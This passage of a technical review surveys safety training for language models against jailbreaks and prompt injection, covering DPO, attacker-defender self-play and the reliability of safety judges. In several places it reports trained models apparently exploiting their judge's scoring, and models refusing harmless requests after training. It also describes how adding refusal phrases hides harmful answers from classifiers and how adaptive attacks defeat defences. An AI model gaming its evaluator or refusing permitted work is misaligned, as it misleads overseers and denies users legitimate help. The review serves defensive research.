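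Adding general data to the training set also weakened the protection. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on their own pairs plus 11,500 from HH-RLHF, its attack success rate fell only to 26.0%. They attribute this to HH-RLHF's subjective labels and a conflict between the aims of the two datasets. The preferred reply in HH-RLHF can be harmful, so some of those pairs may have taught the model to comply. Mixing Egida with a different general dataset also gave less protection, so poor labels in HH-RLHF can't be the whole explanation.

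### Harmful requests that sound harmless

DPO was much less successful with models that use tools. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) studied models connected to a computer's files through the model context protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The requests in its dataset would lead to harm such as stolen credentials, but they sound like casual favours and avoid alarming words. Halloran derived them from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, using language models for most of the conversion.

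For each harmful request, the chosen response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected response was the set of tool commands that would carry out the attack. For harmless requests, the chosen response used the tools correctly and the rejected one used them incorrectly. Halloran trained on 4,410 pairs and tested on 115 new harmful requests, sampling ten answers to each. A request counted as strictly refused only if the model refused all ten times.

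Llama 3.1 8B was the best model both before and after DPO, strictly refusing 23.8% of the requests before and about a third after. The relative improvement averaged 87% across all models but only 45% for reasoning models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Training one of these reasoning models several times longer did not help much. The paper also gives average strict refusal as 8.5% before DPO and 6.7% after, which is hard to reconcile with an average improvement of 87%, so the results for individual models are a better guide.

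Strict refusal is a harsh measure, because a model with an independent 90% chance of refusing each attempt would refuse all ten only 35% of the time. A score of one third therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers were harmful, and it isn't directly comparable with Egida's attack success rates. But if a model has access to someone's files, one failure in ten attempts can do serious damage.

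The preference pairs may have been part of the problem. Halloran did not collect the rejected responses by attacking the models, so they may have been lists of commands that the models would never have written in that form. The fixed refusal also contained no explanation of why a particular request was dangerous.

The same examples worked better in the prompt than in DPO training. Halloran built a system that finds harmful and harmless requests in the training data that are similar to the new request and adds them to the prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to 73.4% strict refusal with no further training, and to 79.8% when combined with DPO. With all of these methods, the models still accepted nearly all the harmless test requests. The examples evidently contained enough information to identify many of the attacks, but DPO had not trained the model to use it.

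### Obeying the wrong instruction

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses preference pairs to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in documents that a model reads. To build each pair, it takes an ordinary example from an instruction dataset and inserts an instruction from another example into its data. The chosen response answers the user, and the rejected response obeys the inserted instruction.

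Neither response in a pair has to be harmful. An accurate paragraph about dinosaurs is a bad answer if the user asked for a computer program. This makes the pairs easy to produce, because the dataset already contains both answers and nobody has to judge which is safer. It also means the model learns which instruction to follow rather than which subjects to refuse, so the training doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

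Comparing SecAlign with an earlier defence, StruQ, gives an unusually direct test of whether training on rejected responses adds anything to imitation. When the data contains an injected instruction, StruQ trains the model only to imitate the correct answer, while SecAlign also uses a rejected answer. In one older Llama model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the wrong answer to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the correct answer less likely. This fits the argument that imitation alone does little to make harmful responses less likely.

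A larger gap doesn't guarantee safety, but in this case the attack results improved too. The table gives the highest success rate among three attacks that use automated search to find effective wording, none of which the models had seen in training:

| Model | No defence | StruQ (imitation) | SecAlign (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

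On a broader test with a different injected task in each example, StruQ let fewer attacks through than SecAlign, but its answers to the real requests had become much worse. In comparisons with the original model, where 50% means equal quality, StruQ scored 18.9% and SecAlign 46.6%. The rejected response seems to have helped the model resist the injection without losing the ability to answer the user.

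That advantage did not carry over to larger models doing more complicated tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require tools. Even with no attack present, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The original training data had always put the injected instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's.

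They made two changes. They put about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data, and they had the original model write both the chosen and rejected responses. They also tried responses from GPT-5 and from text-davinci-003, the old OpenAI model behind SecAlign's original data:

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, SEP |
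|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Own responses, injection at the end | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Own responses, varied position (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 responses, varied position | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| text-davinci-003 responses, varied position | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |

SEP is a set of simpler tasks, each with its own injected instruction. SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is almost meaningless, because a model that completes only 6% of its own tasks will rarely complete the attacker's either. The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% occurred only with Llama 3.3 70B, which had often failed to use its tools properly before the training. Three other models completed slightly fewer tasks after it.

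The GPT-5 result is further evidence for using self-generated responses. Every pair had the right answer on each side, and GPT-5 presumably wrote good answers, yet the model trained on them obeyed far more injected instructions than the one trained on its own responses. The researchers think that text unlike the model's own distracts it from learning about security. That can't be the full explanation, because responses from text-davinci-003 were also unlike the model's own and gave about the same security as self-generated ones, though they made the model much less useful.

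Fixed tests overstate how well defences of this kind work, because attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat it much more often. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge it for Meta-SecAlign. Some researchers therefore train models against attackers that keep learning during training.

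### Can the judge be trusted?

Egida's results depend on Llama Guard 3, which labelled every test answer as safe or unsafe. To check its labels, five of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers from ten models, with three people reading each answer. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* reports that Llama Guard's labels matched people's 77.67% of the time, excluding answers that people marked as uncertain. People agreed with each other 75.48% of the time, and the paper concludes that Llama Guard is reliable.

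The two percentages appear to measure different things. The first compares the judge with one person at a time, while the second seems to require all three people to agree, which is harder. The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison. All three people gave the same label to 726 answers, and exactly two agreed on another 247. Each answer has three pairs of people, so the share of pairs that agreed is:

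$$\frac{3 \times 726 + 247}{3 \times 1000} \approx 80.8\%$$

This calculation counts "uncertain" as a label, and leaving it out would probably raise the result. Two people therefore agreed with each other somewhat more often than a person agreed with Llama Guard. People also had different thresholds. Out of 600 answers each, one person marked 175 as unsafe and another marked 243.

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of training. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $r$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured attack success rate is:

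$$A = r\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay the same, a fall of $d$ in the true rate produces a measured fall of $(r-f)\,d$, which is smaller than $d$. Random mistakes by the judge would therefore make the training look less effective than it is. The danger is that training could change how harmful answers are worded, so that the judge catches fewer of them and $r$ falls.

Refusal wording can have this effect. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted short refusal phrases into harmful responses without changing the rest of the text. They tested nine safety classifiers, including the version of Llama Guard 3 that judged Egida. In the most vulnerable classifier, WildGuard, at least one of three refusal phrases at the start changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of harmful responses. Unrelated phrases did so for 0.7%.

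The likely cause is the classifiers' training data. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, none labeled harmful. A classifier can therefore learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety without checking the rest of the response. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe answers were much less sensitive to that wording. Meta hasn't published Llama Guard 3's training data, so its weakness may have another cause.

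Feng and colleagues measured how often Llama Guard 3 catches harmful responses and how often a refusal phrase hides one it had caught. Both columns are shares of all the harmful responses in a test set, and the second counts a response if any of the three phrases worked:

| Test set and position of the phrase | Caught without a phrase | Hidden by a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, start | 62.4% | 6.4% |
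| WildGuardTest, end | 62.4% | 10.6% |
| Aegis2 Test, start | 50.8% | 12.2% |
| Aegis2 Test, end | 50.8% | 23.9% |

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after training, but afterwards every harmful answer ends with the most effective of the three phrases. If we use the figures in the last row and ignore false alarms, the measured attack success rate would fall from about 15% to 8%, even though the model would be no safer. Even this extreme case couldn't explain Egida's largest reductions, but it could explain part of the smaller ones.

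Nobody has reported how often Egida's trained models attach refusal wording to harmful answers. This could realistically happen, because the chosen responses in their training data were mostly refusals and cautious explanations. The human check of 1,000 answers doesn't rule this out, since all of them came from models without the Egida training. Llama Guard also filtered the chosen responses and apparently helped to select the rejected ones. If it did, harmful answers that it tends to miss would be absent from the training pairs and uncounted in the test.

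Jiang and colleagues met a similar problem in 2024. They compared four existing judges with human labels on 100 answers, and the judges agreed with people only 33% to 71% of the time. Many harmful answers came with a warning that the text was fictional or that nobody should use it, and the judges treated them as safe. The original Llama Guard missed 75% of the harmful answers. The researchers then wrote new instructions for Llama 3 70B, telling it to look for detailed plans or suspicious hints, and agreement rose to 96%. They used this judge for their own results, which makes the way *Red Queen* measured its reductions more credible, even though its test attacks were less varied than Egida's.

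Developers can also repair an existing classifier. Feng and colleagues switched off 1.9% of the internal components they examined in Llama Guard 3. After this change, adding refusal phrases to the start of harmful responses in WildGuardTest hid only 0.4% of them from the classifier. It also caught 77.3% of the unmodified harmful responses, up from 62.4%. Researchers could find out how much of the Egida models' measured improvement is real by rescoring their answers with a repaired judge and having people label a sample from before and after training.

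## Does training an attacker and a defender together work better?

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the target model, the defender, learns to refuse them. Some researchers therefore train a second model, the attacker, to write new ones. The attacker trains against each improved version of the defender, and its latest prompts go into the defender's next batch of training data.

Researchers usually describe this as a min-max problem, an idea that comes from making image classifiers robust. Applied to preference pairs, the problem is:

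$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; \mathcal{L}_\theta(x', y_w, y_l)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites of the prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss on a single pair. The inner step finds the rewrite that the model handles worst, and the outer step trains the model on it. Ordinary DPO is the special case in which the original prompt is the only allowed version. Nobody can search every rewrite, so the attacker proposes a few and training uses the most effective one.

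In this formula, the prompt changes but the two responses stay the same. Some methods do this by reusing responses from an existing dataset. Others have the defender answer each new attack, so the rejected response is also new. Only the second approach shows what the defender would currently write under attack.

### New prompts with old answers

Adversarial Preference Learning, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes only the prompt. The attacker and defender start as copies of the same model and train for 30 rounds. Each round has five steps:

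1. Sample 1,024 conversations from HH-RLHF, each with its original chosen and rejected responses.
2. Have the attacker rewrite the user's last message in eight ways, with instructions to make it more harmful.
3. Score each rewrite by how far it tilts the defender towards the rejected response.
4. Train the attacker with DPO, using the highest-scoring rewrite as its chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as its rejected response.
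5. Train the defender with DPO on the highest-scoring rewrite and the two original HH-RLHF responses.

The score of a rewrite $x'$ is:

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}$$

The first term is high when the defender, $\pi_{\text{def}}$, assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The second term subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same quantity for the reference model. The score uses only the models' probabilities, so the method needs no judge model during training.

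When $\alpha$ is 1, the score is the DPO margin with its sign reversed, so the highest-scoring rewrite is the one with the highest DPO loss, as the min-max formula requires. Yet this setting did worst of the six tested. One likely reason is that the defender and the reference model start out identical, so every rewrite initially scores zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from.

The best value was 0.2, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 60 prompts and judged the trained model's answers more harmless on 83% of them. The figure was 72% at both 0.1 and 0.4, a difference of seven prompts that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used this measure to compare settings, so the 83% is probably somewhat too high.

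HarmBench is a better test. The table shows attack success rates for Mistral 7B. In the frozen version, the attacker never learns, but it still produces eight rewrites and the defender still trains on the best one.

| Attack | Before training | DPO | Frozen attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 56.25% | 32.50% | 31.25% | 11.25% |
| Rewritten by another model | 46.25% | 33.00% | 30.50% | 16.00% |
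| The same, with examples of successful attacks | 43.75% | 33.75% | 37.50% | 23.75% |
| Optimised suffix added to the request | 67.50% | 58.75% | 55.00% | 41.25% |

The frozen attacker did little better than ordinary DPO, and did worse on one attack. Training the attacker made a clear difference on all four attacks. In another version, an external reward model scored the rewrites, and the success rate on plain requests was 22.50%. That attacker mostly wrote fictional pretexts, while the one trained on the formula above used more varied phrasing, including irony and loaded assumptions.

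The defender's large improvement on plain requests is surprising, because these requests contain no disguise. The attacker's instructions may explain it. Many HH-RLHF prompts are fairly mild, and an attacker that learns to make them more harmful would produce prompts closer to HarmBench's requests. The defender also refused many more harmless prompts after training, so part of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusals.

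Keeping the old responses has other drawbacks. The rejected HH-RLHF reply may be harmless, and it may not fit the rewritten prompt, because the method doesn't check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. A rewritten prompt can also score well without ever causing a harmful answer, because an old harmful reply that becomes a thousand times more likely may still be too unlikely to appear.

The gains on Llama 3 8B, which was much safer to begin with, were small. Plain requests succeeded 7.50% of the time before training and 6.25% after training with DPO or either version of the new method. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 16.25% to 13.75% with both the frozen and the trained attacker. These differences are only one or two prompts if the test used 80, as the figures suggest. The exception was the attack that includes successful examples, whose success rate fell from 17.50% to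 6.25% with the trained attacker but only to 13.75% with the frozen one.

### Attacks without words

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Instead of writing text, an attacker can change these numbers slightly in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. The changed embedding usually doesn't match any real word, so no user could type it, but finding it takes much less computation than searching for an effective phrase.

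*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) combines such attacks with preference pairs in a method called CAPO. For a safe answer $y_w$ and a harmful one $y_l$, it uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

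Here $\delta$ is the change to the prompt's embeddings. The model being trained gets the altered prompt, while the reference model gets the original. The trained model must therefore learn to prefer the safe answer even when the attack pushes it toward the harmful one.

The squared loss comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO. DPO always rewards a larger margin, but this loss has a target margin of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 2 nats when $\beta$ is 0.25, and exceeding the target increases the loss. This should limit DPO's problem of continually lowering the probability of rejected responses. The paper argues that the loss also keeps the model close enough to its starting point to prevent it from learning to refuse everything, so CAPO leaves out the ordinary helpful examples that similar methods add.

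Wang and colleagues included CAPO in their comparison. On Mistral 7B, it was about as good as DPO on plain requests (attack success rates were 33.75% for CAPO and 32.50% for DPO) and somewhat better against optimised suffixes (53.75% and 58.75%). On Llama 3 8B, the suffix attack succeeded 23.19% of the time after CAPO, up from 16.25% before it. Wang and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and CAPO might do better with more tuning.

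Researchers have since tried to connect changes in embeddings to attacks made of real words. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some word-based attacks while using a similar amount of compute. It also cites a theoretical explanation of why embedding attacks help against written jailbreaks. All of these methods make the prompt harder, but CAPO and Adversarial Preference Learning take both answers from a dataset.

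### New answers as well as new prompts

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method from Meta that makes new preference pairs throughout training. It starts with a plain request, called a seed, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two disguised versions of the seed, and the defender gives two answers to each version. A judge model then picks the better answer in each pair, and the other becomes the rejected response.

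For a harmless seed, the better answer is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, the better answer is the one with the better "deflection", which means withholding the harmful information while still offering something safe and related. The judge's instructions give a flat refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10. The defender gets only the disguised prompt, but the judge compares the answers against the original seed, so the disguise doesn't affect its information about what the user wanted.

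The attacker disguises each seed request, trying to make the defender comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The harmless requests are needed because a defender facing only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything. The judge also checks that each disguised prompt keeps the seed's meaning, since otherwise the attacker could win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

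Both models train with DPO. The defender's loss is the usual one, with the disguised prompt as $x$ and the defender's own two answers as $y_w$ and $y_l$. The attacker's loss has the same form but compares two disguised prompts, $x_w$ and $x_l$, for the same seed $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{att}}(x_w \mid c,s)}{\pi_{\text{att,ref}}(x_w \mid c,s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{att}}(x_l \mid c,s)}{\pi_{\text{att,ref}}(x_l \mid c,s)}\right)$$

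The attacker receives a label $c$ indicating whether the seed is harmful, and $\pi_{\text{att,ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original attacker. The judge chooses between the two prompts by comparing the defender's better answer to each. The attacker therefore has to find prompts that work even when the defender responds relatively well.

The researchers considered a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. They rejected it because the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish. The defender would lose because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, but the defender would learn nothing about resisting real attacks. With the aims reversed, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or vice versa.

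They also gave the two models separate parameters. A single model playing both roles would receive conflicting updates, and a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to release. The separate attacker is also useful for testing other models. With ten attempts per request, it broke the original Qwen 2.5 7B on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 45.0% for PAIR.

The table shows the defender's results before and after training. WildJailbreak supplied both the seeds and one of the tests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. In ArenaHard, a judge model compares answers to difficult requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

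| | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
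| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| ArenaHard score | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| MMLU score | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

Qwen became much safer with few drawbacks, but Llama's results are more mixed. Llama began refusing nearly a third of harmless requests that were disguised to look suspicious, although it answered slightly more of the plainly worded harmless requests in XSTest. The researchers attribute the refusals to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough difficult harmless prompts. Llama also improved very little on DAN, where three other defences, tested on the similar Llama 3 8B, had attack success rates of 1% or less.

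One of those three, LifelongSA, also alternates between training an attacker and a defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it only 0.1% of the time, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless disguised prompts and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard.

The attack prompts in the table were fixed in advance. Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that could adapt to the trained models. On Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of TAP, a related method that explores several rewrites at once, fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third attack, which adds an optimised suffix of nonsense text to the prompt, still worked 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. It makes sense that the defender is weaker against this attack, because AdvGame's attacker writes readable text.

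The researchers changed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. These results are for Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| IPO loss instead of DPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
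| No averaged copy | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| Rewards instead of pairs (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Freezing the attacker had less effect than changing the judge. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the training curves looked better but the model was less safe, which suggests it had learned to exploit the judge's scoring. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards during training, and the researchers suspect the model was exploiting that judge too.

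Removing the averaged copy of each model hurt results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak the most. In the full method, this copy is a running average of the model's recent versions and generates the training text, so the text lags slightly behind the model being trained. The paper describes the averaging constant, 0.95, as a decay rate, which normally means that the average changes slowly, but its formula would make the copy 95% new at every step. The algorithm also returns the averaged copy as the final model, so the benefit could come from steadier training data, the averaging itself, or both.

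### Rewards instead of pairs

Other researchers train the two roles with rewards, which score each answer by itself. In Self-RedTeam, the method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It disguises a seed prompt, then answers the disguised prompt without access to the reasoning that produced it. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

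The defender is rewarded for giving a harmless answer, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward from the game is the exact opposite of the defender's. Both roles also earn a bonus for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's intent.

If zero-sum training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's answers would be safe on every prompt, at least on average and by the reward model's standard. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns a reward of zero. The defender can then guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium reward can't be negative. If some prompt gave it a negative reward, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium. But a model that refuses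 everything also counts as safe under this result, and real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium.

Paulus and colleagues' objection about gibberish applies less clearly to this reward. A classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender would get full reward on a harmless prompt and lose only the refusal part of the reward on a harmful one. AdvGame's judge also compares the quality of answers, so gibberish would be a bigger problem there. The ablations don't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so this part of the argument is untested.

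Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions of Qwen 2.5 14B also trained on ordinary examples to preserve conversational ability. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The self-play model answered slightly fewer of the harmless disguised prompts (96.9% against 98.8%).

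Their experiments also show why the defender needs to keep changing. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once one tactic works reliably against a frozen defender, training does little to push the attacker toward others.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a similar reward but give the attacker and defender separate parameters. They first teach the attacker 20 ways of disguising a request, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. The two models then take turns, with one frozen while the other trains for 15 steps. The training method is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

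$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, so a harmful answer acts as a rejected response. In a group of four with three equally good safe answers and one harmful one, training pushes the harmful answer down three times as strongly as it pushes each safe answer up. If all four get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the defender learns nothing from the prompt. Preference pairs have a related problem, because a judge must reject one response even when both are equally safe refusals.

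On Qwen 2.5 7B, MAGIC cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. But the judge in this test, Qwen3Guard, also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, the improvement looks roughly half as large under an independent judge, GPT-4o. The success rate fell from 25.6% to 13.4% under GPT-4o, compared with 25.0% to 1.9% under Qwen3Guard. The two judges gave similar rates for the original model, so the defender may have learned to write harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's more detailed scoring makes it stricter.

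MACE, from Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, searches for attacks more systematically. It builds a tree in which each branch applies one of eight types of rewriting, up to eight rewrites deep, and tests up to 50 candidates per request. Both models then train on rewards from GPT-4. The training gives extra weight to attacks that rarely succeed or take many rewrites to find. If $S$ of $N$ searches succeed and the attack takes $L$ rewrites, its difficulty is:

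$$d = 1 - \frac{S}{N L}$$

The defender gets more credit for a safe answer to a difficult attack and a larger penalty for failing on an easy one. Each round also reuses earlier attacks that still work after the defender's update. Training runs for four rounds, and most of the improvement comes in the first two.

Across four models and three attacks, the average attack success rate was 8.8% with MACE, 11.9% with the best alternative defence and 65.1% with no defence. Half of this score comes from a search for standard refusal phrases, so a safe answer without such a phrase counts as half a success for the attacker. This favours models that give stock refusals and would penalise the deflections that AdvGame encourages. MACE also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by about two percentage points on each of the three models tested.

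Comparisons between these methods also depend on who trains and evaluates the models. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama 3.1 8B model answered 93.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Paulus and colleagues trained their own version with the public code, used a different judge, and got 72.8%. AdvGame's 69.9% looks similar to the second figure but much worse than the first.

### What causes the improvement?

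A model trained in one of these loops gets attacks that change over time, often gets new rejected responses, and sometimes gets more training as well. Four of the studies help to isolate the first of these by comparing a trained attacker with a frozen one or a fixed set of attacks:

| Method and model | Test | Before training | Frozen attacker or fixed attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
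| Adversarial Preference Learning, Mistral 7B | HarmBench, plain requests | 56.3% | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 2.5 7B | HarmBench, disguised requests | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| MAGIC, Qwen 2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

Training the attacker usually helps, but how much varies widely. In AdvGame, the version with a frozen attacker achieved 87% of the full method's improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of its improvement on HarmBench. In MAGIC, the frozen version resisted attacks better than the full method but refused more harmless requests, answering 81.2% of XSTest's safe prompts compared with 94.5% for the full method. A trained attacker may be most useful for finding harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses.

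Li and Song report that freezing MACE's attacker raises the attack success rate by "12.8%" but don't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. The rate would rise from 8.8% to about 9.9% if the increase is relative, or to 21.6% if it is in percentage points.

Extra training probably isn't the main explanation. In Adversarial Preference Learning, every version trained for the same number of rounds on the same number of examples. Plain DPO used a $\beta$ ten times higher than the frozen version's, which makes those two hard to compare, but this doesn't affect the comparison between frozen and trained attackers. The evidence from Self-RedTeam is less clear, because self-play used about 50% more training samples than fixed attacks and took 44% to 48% longer. But when both versions also trained on ordinary examples, as in the table, they took about the same time on Llama 3.1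 8B.

Having the defender generate new responses during training may matter more than updating the attacker. A frozen attacker added almost nothing to DPO when the responses came from HH-RLHF, but it worked very well in AdvGame, where the defender kept generating new ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models, prompts and judges. New responses also aren't enough by themselves, since AdvGame's GRPO version trained on them too and did much worse on Qwen. No study has used the same attacker with both old and new responses.

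AdvGame also omits a simple baseline, ordinary DPO on a fixed set of the model's own failures, as in Egida. Researchers could build one by saving the attacks and answer pairs from a finished AdvGame run and using them to train a fresh copy of the original model. If that copy became as safe as the AdvGame-trained model, the loop's main benefit would be the data it produces. AdvGame takes up to 48 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, while Egida's training runs cost about $3 for a small model. Reusing the saved data for other models might work less well, since Egida found that the most effective attacks differ between models.

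## Does the training make models refuse harmless requests?

Training against harmful answers often makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Some models barely change, but one ended up refusing almost half of XSTest's safe prompts. The harmful answers may not be the main cause, because the chosen responses in safety pairs are usually refusals, and the pairs often include no harmless prompts.

### A doubling that may not be over-refusal

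Wang and colleagues tested their attacker-defender method, Adversarial Preference Learning, on XSTest as well as on attacks. The table compares the success rate of plain harmful requests with the XSTest refusal rate:

| Training | Mistral 7B, attack success | Mistral 7B, XSTest refusals | Llama 3 8B, attack success | Llama 3 8B, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 20.00% | 7.50% | 44.00% |
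| CAPO | 33.75% | 28.67% | 7.50% | 44.03% |
| DPO | 32.50% | 29.33% | 6.25% | 45.56% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.25% | 31.56% | 6.25% | 44.22% |
| Attacker trained with a reward model | 22.50% | 38.44% | 7.50% | 44.89% |
| Full method | 11.25% | 40.89% | 6.25% | 45.56% |

The better a version of Mistral resisted harmful requests, the more XSTest prompts it refused. The paper describes the XSTest figure as a false refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts. If that description is correct, the full method doubled over-refusal in Mistral but hardly changed it in Llama, which already refused 44% of harmless prompts.

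The paper still calls the trained model's utility "competitive" because the model scored 6.59 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, compared with 6.78 before training, and a judge preferred its answers 46.52% of the time in a head-to-head comparison. Both tests consist mostly of ordinary requests, so a model could do well on them and still refuse anything that looks suspicious. The paper doesn't mention the XSTest figures when discussing its results, though it acknowledges in the limitations section that false refusals increased.

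The XSTest figures don't fit the paper's description of them. With 250 prompts, each refusal adds 0.4 percentage points, so a rate of 40.89% is impossible. Eleven of the twelve rates in the table match a whole number of refusals out of 450, the size of the full XSTest set, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the researchers ran the full set, a perfect model would refuse only the unsafe prompts, or 44.4% of the total. Llama's 44% would then be close to ideal. That seems more likely than a 44% false refusal rate, since Paulus and colleagues found that the similar Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer only about 16% of the safe prompts.

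Mistral's refusals would have risen from 90 to 184, and many of the 94 new ones could be correct. Its attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, and an equal change on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts would add 90 refusals. This is an inference, and only separate figures for the safe and unsafe prompts could confirm it. Without them, the doubling is weak evidence that the method causes over-refusal.

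### Larger datasets and sensitive models

The Egida paper, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, measured how often four models refused the safe prompts in OR-Bench. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in three of them. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, was the safest after training. On both the standard set and the hard subset, its refusal rate rose sharply after 2,000 training pairs and passed 20% with close to 4,000.

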